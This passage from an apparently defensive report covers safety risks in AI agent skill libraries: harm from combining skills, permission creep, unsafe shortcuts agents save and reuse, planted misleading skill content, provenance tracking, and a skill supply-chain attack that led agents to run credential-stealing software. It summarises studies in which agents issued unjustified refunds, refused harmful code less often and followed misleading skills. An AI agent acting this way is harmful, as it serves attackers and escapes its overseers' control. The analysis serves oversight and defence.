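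Some combinations pass along trust instead of private data. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, built test cases from skills that look safe one at a time and measured whether agents caused harm when they used them together:

- In the first group, one skill finds something and another acts on it. Harm was close to zero with single skills and reached 33.6% with both, even though the instructions described an ordinary task.
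- In the second, one skill produces a favourable security assessment, which makes the agent more willing to take a risky step such as installing a harmful skill. The harmful outcome followed in more than 96% of trials on four of the five models.
- In the third, the agent treats advice as approval. Risky approvals rose from 15.7% to 27.0%.

Limits on permissions and data could prevent many failures in the first group but would often miss the other two. Suppose one skill checks suppliers' paperwork and writes that an invoice "appears complete", and the agent takes this as approval to pay. The limits wouldn't stop the payment, because the payment skill is allowed to make payments and no private data has leaked. To prevent it, the firm could require approval through a separate system that agents can't write to.

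Xie and colleagues designed their cases to contain a harmful path, so the percentages measure how often agents follow one. The percentages are little help in estimating how many such paths exist in ordinary libraries.

### How revisions widen permissions

Permissions tend to accumulate because agents notice a missing one more readily than an unnecessary one. If the date skill can't write to a table, the import fails and an agent has a reason to revise the skill. But imports still succeed when the skill has a permission it never needs, such as deleting records, so nothing prompts an agent to remove it. Suppose each revision has a 10% chance of adding a permission and no revision removes any. After 20 revisions, there is an 88% chance that the skill has at least one permission it did not start with. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one sees small, reasonable additions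 and can miss how much the skill's permissions have grown since the founding version.

A revision can also widen a skill by dropping a condition. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls one form of this "dual-use boundary loss". An agent learns an automated procedure from a task that collects sensitive data or sends it to an unverified destination. It keeps the procedure but loses the distinction between that task and harmless ones, so the unsafe behaviour becomes the default. Eight of the paper's 25 test sequences are built around this pattern, but the main results combine it with two others, so they do not show how much harm it causes by itself.

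A skill can also come to be used more widely without anyone revising it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer records, using a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. The agent later used the tool on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could help identify patients. This is a copying error even though the file didn't change, as with the London date skill in New York. A reviewer who approved the tool for customer records would not have considered medical ones.

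### Shortcuts that agents save because they worked

Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent that stored its past actions and the ratings it received. Its behaviour was stable for 50 rounds. It then gave a refund for an unreasonable request, though nobody had told it to. The simulated user gave it a high rating, and the agent concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. By round 60, its performance on the safety test had collapsed.

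In a larger test, the researchers wrote the histories themselves. They gave seven models 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which an action that had earned praise before would now harm the user or the business. The models chose a harmful action in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the histories. Telling them to treat past experience as reference material and decide independently reduced the rate to 51.4%. The researchers chose the examples to mislead the models, so the test shows how strongly a bad record can influence an agent, but not how often agents produce such records.

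The researchers used a different test for tools that agents write themselves. Each of 25 cases had two similar tasks. The first was harmless, and the agent could write and save a tool while doing it. The second required more care, for example because the agent had to unpack an archive that could place files in the wrong folder. A language model judged the runs and found unsafe behaviour in 65.5% of the second tasks across eight models. This total includes 34.5% where the saved tool itself was unsafe and 31.0% where the agent used a sound tool unsafely.

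Lin and colleagues cite this experiment as showing vulnerable tools in over 76% of cases, a figure that also appears in the original paper's introduction. The detailed results give 76% as the rate for the worst model, GPT-4o, and 56% for the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 25 cases per model, the difference between them is only five cases.

Nobody planted a faulty tool in this experiment, but each case targeted a known type of vulnerability, so the rate in everyday work could be much lower. The reported rates also lack a comparison with agents that had to write new code for the second task, and such agents might have made the same mistakes.

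Ordinary experience can also make an agent more likely to carry out harmful requests. Shao and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of real software problems and save the strategies it learned. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code and completed 0.6%. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% and completed 20.6%. The model could presumably write such code already, so the strategies probably weakened its refusals more than they added to its skills. Perhaps pages of advice on solving coding problems led it to treat every request as another problem to solve. Giving the agent equally long advice on an unrelated subject would help test this.

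### Planted faults and ordinary accumulation

Researchers usually test how well a harmful procedure survives in a library by planting one. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, each of the 25 sequences contains nine malicious tasks, nine related harmless ones, and three final harmless tasks in a new session. Only the skill library carries over from one task to the next. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up an automatic step that sends private settings to an outside address, and to save it as the standard procedure. In a later session, somebody asks only for the standard procedure, and the agent sends the settings again.

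The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent software and methods for learning skills, all with the model MiniMax-M2.7. Every combination saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. The average rate of harm on the final tasks was 13.1%. When harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones, it fell to 1.5%.

That 1.5% (23 of 1,575 tasks) is the experiment's most direct estimate of harm from ordinary accumulation, but even those 23 may be mistakes by the language model that judged them. On a sample that people also labelled, the same judge reported harm in 12 of about 270 harmless runs, or 4.4%. Such a low rate is hard to reconcile with a separate test of two combinations, where harm was already 16.0% before any malicious tasks, although the same two combinations averaged 4.0% when all their tasks were harmless. If the 16.0% is correct, something other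 than the planted tasks was causing much of the harm in that test.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSafetyBench*, measured how far skill content can steer an agent when the user's request is harmless. They adapted 47 *SkillsBench* tasks into 155 cases by planting misleading material in skills and their accompanying files. A program checked whether the agent did what the material was designed to make it do. Across nine pairings of software and model, the rate ranged from 15.5% of cases for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 50.3% for GLM-5.1 in Codex. GLM-5.1 was less vulnerable in Claude Code, at 33.5%, so the surrounding software matters as well as the model.

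Misleading examples, summaries and reference material succeeded in 58.7% of cases on average, while attempts to redirect how programs run succeeded in only 19.2%. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed more tasks than any other pairing (42.6%) but still behaved unsafely in 41.8% of cases. These rates show what can happen once bad material is in a skill. Jin and colleagues did not test skills that change over time, so their benchmark doesn't measure how often a library produces such material by itself.

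The studies found insecure tools, unjustified refunds and fewer refusals even when nobody had planted a malicious skill. None clearly shows that a library built from harmless work gave an agent a dangerous ability it lacked before. The fall in refusals comes closest to a dangerous change that nobody asked for, but the agent still wrote harmful code only when someone requested it. The 23 suspected cases in Mao and colleagues' control would be closer still if people confirmed them.

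### Does selection ever remove an ability?

Lin and colleagues argue that dangerous abilities stay in a library once they enter it, which they call the capability ratchet. Selection favours agents that can do more, so it seldom removes abilities, and each new one can combine with those already there. Selection can also remove protection, because a safety check slows an agent down and sometimes blocks a task. They reason from how selection works and do not measure how often libraries lose abilities. (The ratchet is unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' system of the same name.)

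The claim that abilities only increase is not literally true. Both *Selm* and the system from Zhang and colleagues retire skills, and Yu and colleagues' limited skill bank accidentally evicted useful geometry skills. Li describes a system that undoes a revision if success on three recent tasks falls by more than 20%. Lin and colleagues write that Hermes, an agent that creates its own skills, keeps them indefinitely, but Mao and colleagues describe a maintenance routine in Hermes that marks skills as stale after 30 days and after 90 days moves them to an archive from which they can be restored.

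A weaker version of the argument still holds. These systems remove skills that fail, go unused or add nothing, so a dangerous skill that works well would stay. Many libraries remove even less. Ma and colleagues observe that systems designed for growth rarely revisit stored skills.

Removing a skill from the library also doesn't always remove the ability from the model. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows a model that trains while it uses a library. The system removed one skill because it made results worse, and retired another because the model no longer needed it. The model's mastery of the second skill's task had risen from 0.5 to 0.97, while the skill's measured benefit remained zero. The model kept this ability after the system retired the skill.

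Descendants can preserve an ability too. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, the system retired 89 of 139 skills, or 64%. If it had retired each skill independently with that probability, an ability found in only one skill would have had a 64% chance of disappearing, compared with 11% for an ability shared by five descendants.

Mao and colleagues' tests of protective measures provide a more direct check on the ratchet. Their method, SafeEvolve, has a language model read each new skill along with its history and mark unsafe passages. A second step may delete or narrow those passages but cannot add text. When a task ends in harm, SafeEvolve counts it against every skill the agent retrieved, and it retires skills that accumulate too much evidence of harm. The researchers compared this with a version that used the same controls but considered only usefulness, and with SecureClaw, an existing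 set of security rules. Each row covers 150 final tasks, after learning that included malicious ones:

| Protection | Tasks with harm | Tasks where the agent retrieved an unsafe skill | Useful work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 35.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 8.0% | 30.7% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 24.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 8.7% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 11.3% | 52.0% |

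Selecting only for usefulness cut harm by more than half, which the ratchet argument would not predict. But agents still retrieved unsafe skills almost as often as before, so much of the dangerous material stayed in the library. SafeEvolve was much better at keeping such skills away from agents, though its agents caused harm in only one fewer task than SecureClaw's and completed far less useful work. Mao and colleagues report in their summary that SafeEvolve keeps usefulness within 0.4 points, but that figure applies to the learning tasks. In the new session, usefulness fell by 12.7 points.

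Much of that loss of useful work came from retiring whole skills. Without safety-based retirement, SafeEvolve's agents completed 60.7% of the useful work instead of 40.7%, while harm rose only from 4.0% to 5.3%, or from six tasks to eight. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, reduces the loss by testing each repaired skill on harmless tasks and setting doubtful skills aside before retiring them. The equivalent for the import skill that switches off the duplicate check would be to delete that step and confirm that ordinary files still load. The firm would keep a working import procedure, but files with repeated invoice numbers would fail again until somebody found a safe way to handle them.

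## Recording and reconstructing a skill's ancestry

After the London firm deletes the step that switches off the duplicate check, it has to find every other skill that picked up the same shortcut. Searching by name won't find them all, because a descendant can have a new name and share almost no text with its source. The firm needs a provenance record for each skill, showing where the skill came from, how it was tested and who approved it. Without these records, it has to infer ancestry from how similar the skills look.

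### What a provenance record contains

The table shows a possible record for the payment skill, which an agent wrote after reading the London date skill.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | 7c20… | Identifies this exact version |
| Parent versions | None | Finds the versions that an author revised or merged |
| Skills in context | London date skill, version a41f…, full text | Finds skills that may have influenced this one |
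| Authoring model | Model, version and agent software | Finds other skills that may share the model's habits |
| Tests passed | One overdue London invoice, with the date of the test and the model that ran it | Shows which faults the tests could have caught |
| Permissions | Read invoices, send email | Reveals permissions that earlier versions lacked |
| Approver | Finance manager, for version 7c20… | Shows which version a person reviewed |

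A content hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a skill's files. Changing a single character changes the hash, whereas a name or version number can stay the same after an edit. The hash should cover the whole folder, including scripts and reference documents. Records of parents, context and approvals should also refer to hashes, because an approval means little if someone has since edited the skill.

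Agent Skills requires very little of this. The six fields in its specification are name, description, license, compatibility, metadata and allowed tools. A version number appears only as an example entry in the free-form metadata field. The format has no field for parents, hashes, tests or approvers. A firm can add its own entries under metadata, but other products don't have to read them.

Other tools fill some of the gaps. GitHub's software writes the source repository, the version and a hash of the source folder into each skill file it installs (GitHub, 2026). This information moves with the file, but anyone who can edit the file can change its stated origin, so the firm should keep its records where the agents that write skills can't alter them. The ClawHub registry keeps each listing's published versions, changelog, stated source and security scan results, according to OpenClaw's *How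 ClawHub Works*. *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest* (Trent, 2026) recommends that a firm's own inventory record each skill's hash, source, permissions, owner and last review date, and that someone other than the author review the skill.

These all help establish where a file came from or who is responsible for it, but none would connect the payment skill to the London date skill, because the only link between the two is that an agent read one before writing the other.

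### A family graph of six skills

Suppose the firm has complete records for six skills:

- **London import** is the original date skill, which reads the day first.
- **New York import** is a revised copy that reads the month first.
- **Combined import** merges the two and tells the agent to use "the format the file uses".
- **Payment reminders** is the payment skill, whose author had London import in context.
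- **Late fees** is a revision of Payment reminders that charges customers for each day overdue.
- **Supplier contacts** updates phone numbers. Its author also had London import in context.

In the graph, solid lines lead from a skill to its revisions and mergers. Dotted lines lead from a skill to other skills that an agent wrote while the first was in its context.

```
                 ┌──> New York import ──┐
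                 ├──────────────────────┴──> Combined import
London import ───┤
                 ├··> Payment reminders ───> Late fees
                 └··> Supplier contacts
```

Someone now reports that London import has misread an American file.

The fault could have reached all five other skills, because following every line forward from London import leads to them. If the records listed only parents, the search would end at New York import and Combined import and miss the two skills that send customers reminders and charges.

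The firm's safest choice is to quarantine all six skills and return each one to use after checking it. New York import can return quickly because it has replaced the day-first rule, and in a test it read 04/03/2026 in a New York file as April 3. Supplier contacts can also return quickly because it doesn't handle dates. The other four stay in quarantine, including Combined import, which can't resolve an ambiguous date.

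The row count can't detect this fault, so the firm needs a test that uses 04/03/2026 in a file from each office. The test for Payment reminders should check when the reminder goes out, and the test for Late fees should check how many days the customer pays for. After a repair, the firm should rerun each skill's older tests in case the repair broke something else. It should repair parents before their descendants, so that nobody bases a new revision on a faulty parent.

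The search also works in the other direction. If a customer complains about a late fee, the firm can follow the lines back to the London import and then forward to the other skills at risk.

### Narrowing a dense graph

When an agent writes a skill with its whole library in context, the ancestry graph gains a link from every existing skill to the new one. If agents write n skills one at a time this way, the graph has n(n − 1)/2 links, or 4,950 for 100 skills. It would have only 99 if context links were left out and each skill after the first had one parent. In the dense graph, a fault could have spread to every later skill, so the graph narrows the search for affected skills no more than a list of creation dates would.

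One remedy is to record how much of each skill the agent saw. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a record for every run that lists the skills involved, their versions, and whether the agent only had access to each skill, selected it, activated it or excluded it. Under the Agent Skills format, many authors will have seen only the description of London import, which does not mention date order, so the firm could start by checking the skills whose authors had read the body. The drawback is that every run, skill, version and decision needs a stable identifier.

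Replaying the writing session can show whether a particular link carried the fault. The firm restores the session in which the agent wrote Payment reminders and has the same model write the skill 20 times with London import in context and 20 times without it. Suppose the day-first rule appears in 16 of the versions written with London import and 3 of those written without it. If p₁ and p₀ are these two shares, the proportion of the 16 faulty versions that depended on London import is at least

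(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.80 − 0.15) / 0.80 = 81%

This estimate has a sampling error, but it makes the London import the likely source. The three faulty versions written without that import suggest that the model sometimes produces the rule on its own.

The replay has to begin before the agent loads London import. Otherwise the session's log will already contain dates that the agent converted with the day-first rule, and the model could infer the rule from those. A replay can also miss a real influence if two skills in context contain the same bad advice, because removing either one leaves the other. Removing both would reveal the influence.

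If the date rule appears in none of 20 replays of Supplier contacts, its true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Supplier contacts might also have inherited a different fault from London import, so the firm should keep the link between them in its records even if it drops Supplier contacts from this search.

### Measures to watch between incidents

An overseer can also use the records to spot trouble before anyone reports a fault. One useful measure is the effective number of lineages, which shows how heavily a population relies on a few founding skills. If pᵢ is the share of runs that use skills from lineage i, then

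effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Five equally used lineages have an effective number of 5. If one lineage accounts for 80% of runs and the other four for 5% each, the effective number is about 1.5, although a simple count of lineages, such as the one Jha and colleagues reported, would still be five. The effective number can therefore fall long before any lineage disappears.

The result depends on which links count as descent. Suppose agents use the firm's six skills equally often. Counting only parents gives three lineages, with three, two and one skills, and an effective number of 2.6. Counting context links as well puts all six skills in one lineage, for an effective number of 1. The firm should report both figures, because skills that look independent when only parents are counted may share a fault through context.

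A second measure is the total change since the founder. Suppose each of 20 revisions makes a skill 3% longer. The final version is 81% longer than the founder (1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81), but a monitor that compares each version with its parent and flags changes above 5% would flag none of the revisions. If each revision instead replaces a random 3% of the lines, about 46% of the founder's lines are gone after 20 revisions.

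Changes in length and wording are only rough guides to how far a skill has drifted, since changing "day" to "month" in one step can matter more than rewriting the introduction. A better check is to run the founder and the latest version on the same fixed cases and count how often the results differ. The overseer should also list any permissions the latest version has that the founder lacked. It is useful to compare the latest version with the last one a person approved, too, because the founder may have been faulty or become outdated.

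The third calculation gives the number of skills a reviewer should inspect. Suppose a share q of the library has a fault, and the review catches it with probability d in any skill that has it. To have a probability c of finding at least one case, the reviewer needs a random sample of

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − qd)

For a 95% chance of finding the fault in a large library, the sample sizes are:

| Share of skills with the fault | Review always catches it | Review catches it half the time |
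|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Finding no instance of a fault in a sample of 59 skills is good evidence that fewer than 5% of the library has that fault, but only if the review can detect it. A row count cannot detect swapped dates, so if the review relies on one, the probability of detection, d, is zero and no sample is large enough. In a library of 200 skills, checking every skill is simpler than sampling for a rare fault.

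### Systems that keep a history

*From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (Hu, Liang and Zhu, 2026) describes a computer-use agent with unusually detailed records. The agent operates desktop programs through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In each round, it attempts a fixed set of tasks with a frozen copy of its skill library. The language model Kimi K2.5 then reviews the results and may create, edit or delete skills for the next round. Every result therefore belongs to a known version of the library.

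The system saves each change separately in Git. It records which task led to each skill, which task prompted each edit, and which version the agent retrieved in each attempt. It also corrects the model's summary by removing skills the agent never loaded and adding loaded skills the model left out. The context field in a provenance record should likewise come from the software that loads the skills, since the model's account may be wrong.

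Hu and colleagues compared this agent with one whose library stayed empty. For the first five rounds neither agent had any skills, so a difference in those rounds can't come from the library. The table gives average scores in percent:

| Program | With library, after round 5 | Empty library, same rounds | Difference | Difference in first five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP (image editing) | 80.2 | 74.4 | +5.7 | −4.0 |
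| VLC (video) | 64.0 | 45.4 | +18.6 | +4.7 |
| Writer (documents) | 63.9 | 52.0 | +11.8 | +9.1 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 74.7 | 62.3 | +12.4 | −6.7 |

The agent with the library did better in all four programs, but in Writer it had most of its lead before it had any skills. Subtracting the early difference leaves a gain of 2.7 points in Writer and 19.1 in Thunderbird. These results come from only one run per condition in each program, so some of the gains may be due to chance.

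In the records for GIMP, 43.3% of the skills the agent retrieved came from a different task than the one it was attempting. Random selection would have given about 96%, because there were 26 tasks. The agent therefore favoured skills from the same task, but it retrieved others often enough for a fault to spread between tasks. Retrieval alone doesn't show that the agent followed a skill or benefited from it.

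The history also shows a failure that would be hard to see in the finished library. One GIMP task, making an image's background transparent, led to three skills. The system edited one of them repeatedly, yet the agent completed the task in only 2 of 35 rounds. Hu and colleagues call this revision churn. The system had accepted the edits because they met rules such as those on format and size, without first testing whether they helped.

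They suspect the real problem lay in the models that choose actions and find the right place to click, which no edit to a skill could fix, but their data can't confirm this. An overseer with the same records could set a limit, such as five edits without a success, and require someone to examine the rest of the system before changing the skill again.

These records would also help to reconstruct context links. Before each change, Kimi K2.5 reads up to five recent attempts at the same task, and the log lists the skills the agent loaded in those attempts. Linking each change to those skills would show which ones could have influenced it through the agent's work.

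*Skill-Pro* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) charts the lineages of two skills, showing when each version appeared, which version it revised and when the system removed it. In the lineage of a skill for eliminating hypotheses, several versions coexisted while the system compared their scores, and version 12 eventually became the stable one.

Mi and colleagues say the library stays efficient because the system removes low-scoring versions. Their lineage chart is weak evidence for this by itself, because the system also deletes near-duplicates and limits the library's size. Those rules could leave one survivor per lineage even if the scores were random. A separate experiment provides better evidence, because the agent's average result in the code-breaking game Mastermind fell from 0.606 to 0.439 when the system removed the oldest skills instead of the lowest-scoring ones. A lineage chart should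 keep removed versions, as this one does, because their descendants may still be in use.

*SkillWiki* (2026) lets users trace a skill's sources, tools, test records and earlier versions in a graph. By default, agents can propose, review and release changes without human involvement, so the approver field needs to show whether a human or an agent approved each version. *VCE-Skill* (2026) treats the changes between successive versions as experience that agents can reuse in later revisions.

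### Reconstructing ancestry from similarity

Public skills rarely come with this much history. In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,470 skills from a public registry, where authors often copy, rename and adapt one another's work without recording it. Matching hashes identified 14.6% of the skills as redundant copies. A detector that also compared metadata, instructions and code found at least one apparent relative for 66.8%. In 95.3% of the matching pairs, the two skills had different authors.

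An adapted skill may keep only part of its source. *SkillTrace* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares wording, code and procedure separately. For the procedure, a language model reduces each skill to a graph of its actions, their order, and the tools and files they use. An ordinary program then compares the graphs. *SkillTrace* flags a pair if any of the three similarities exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that each measure alone would flag 5% of independently written skills that do the same job.

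The table shows the percentage of pairs that each comparison flagged:

| Relationship between the two skills | Wording | Code | Procedure | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with new metadata | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Copied code, other parts rewritten | 42 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Copied documentation, other parts rewritten | 88 | 33 | 82 | 98 |
| Full rewrite by a language model | 31 | 24 | 73 | 78 |
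| Independent skills for the same job | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Independent skill that a model wrote from a task description | 7 | 0 | 10 | 12 |

Procedure is the best single clue to ancestry after a full rewrite, since a new version that still does the job usually keeps many of the same steps. But when most candidates are unrelated, false alarms can outnumber correct matches. Suppose a registry holds 5 full rewrites of the date skill and 200 independent date skills that models wrote from descriptions. At the rates in the table, comparing procedures would flag about 4 of the rewrites and 24 of the independent skills, so only about one flag in seven would be correct.

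The wording comparison would probably miss Payment reminders altogether. It divides the number of distinct words that two skills share by the number that appear in either, and its threshold is 17.2%. Two skills with 50 distinct words each would need to share 15 to reach it, but a single inherited rule about date order might supply only five, and the rest of the payment procedure is different.

Mergers also make ancestry hard to reconstruct. If Combined import resembles both the London and New York skills, it could be a merger of the two or the original from which an agent made two local versions. Similarity has no direction, so it can't distinguish between these histories. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that when skills have several sources, real similarity can exist without a simple relationship between one parent and one descendant.

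Two agents that run on the same model may also write nearly the same date skill independently, so similarity can wrongly suggest that one copied the other. The similarity can still help someone trace a fault, because the model may have made the same mistake both times. If the records name the model that wrote each skill, the firm can test both skills for the fault without treating one as the other's parent.

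Small errors in matching pairs can also join unrelated families. Zhu and colleagues put two skills in the same cluster if a chain of similar pairs connects them, even when the skills at either end have little in common. Their largest cluster contains 61,651 skills, or 45% of the total, which is too many to plausibly be one family.

Their links still help an overseer decide where to look first. The researchers followed links from 938 skills that contained security-relevant code to 6,376 related skills, and found the same code pattern in 2,676 (42%) of the related skills. A reviewer would still have to check whether each case was dangerous.

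Dates can rule out repositories that acquired a skill too late to be its source. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) used Git histories to reconstruct how skills spread across GitHub, covering 2.2 million occasions on which a repository acquired a skill. The method was checked against 1,534 skill folders for which an installer had recorded the actual source. The reconstructed date was within a week of the recorded one in 94.6% of cases, and the recorded source had the skill before the copying repository did in 99.1%.

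Identifying the source was much harder. The method identified the recorded source in only 26.7% of cases because it selects the earlier holder that shares the most skills with the new holder, and that is often a large catalogue. The reconstructed network is therefore better for finding repositories that distribute many skills than for finding a skill's original author.

### Clones that change after copying

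A cloned skill that is harmless when a reviewer approves it can become dangerous within a week. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a July 2026 case involving skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. On July 2, an attacker copied Paperclip's code repository to an account with a similar name. By July 5, the copied skills had appeared on the registry skills.sh, identical to the originals. The attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository on July 6, then altered the skills on July 11 to make agents run software that stole passwords and other credentials.

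The registry and GitHub removed the material on August 2, within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report. By then, the skill family showed more than 1.7 million installations. That total does not count individual users, and it includes installations from before July 11, so it can't show how many people received the harmful versions.

A reviewer who read the skill files on July 5 would have had good reason to approve them. An approval tied to the skill's name would still have covered the altered version, while one tied to a content hash would have lapsed on July 11, provided the hash covered the whole folder. The main files still described legitimate tasks, and the harmful instructions were in a setup document that agents opened only to install Paperclip. A hash of the skill folder would not have revealed malicious code already elsewhere in the repository, so a review also needs to cover any software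 that agents install when following a skill.

Comparing hashes on July 5 would have shown that the skills were exact copies of someone else's. A registry could check who owns the new account when it finds such a match, but it can't block every copy. Most of the similar pairs Zhu and colleagues found also had different authors, and many of those copies may be harmless.

Removing a skill from a registry does not remove it from users' computers. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that people who had installed the skills still had to delete them by hand. A firm with a hash for every installed skill can search for the affected versions, including renamed copies, although an edited copy will have a different hash.

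Corrections to a skill often don't reach its copies. Seddik found that only 20.9% of copied skills followed a later edit to their source. Pinning a skill to one version blocks both harmful updates and fixes, so a firm that pins its skills needs to check the source regularly for fixes.

Overseers can also focus on the repositories that others copy from. Seddik ranked repositories using data from before April 1, 2026, and estimated that removing risky skills from the top 100 would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of high-risk skills. Doing the same for the 100 repositories with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, would have prevented 0.5%. "High-risk" describes what a skill can do, such as run programs, not whether it is malicious. Even a ranking made with hindsight would have prevented only about a quarter of these adoptions, because roughly half involved skills that did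 not yet exist at the time of the review.
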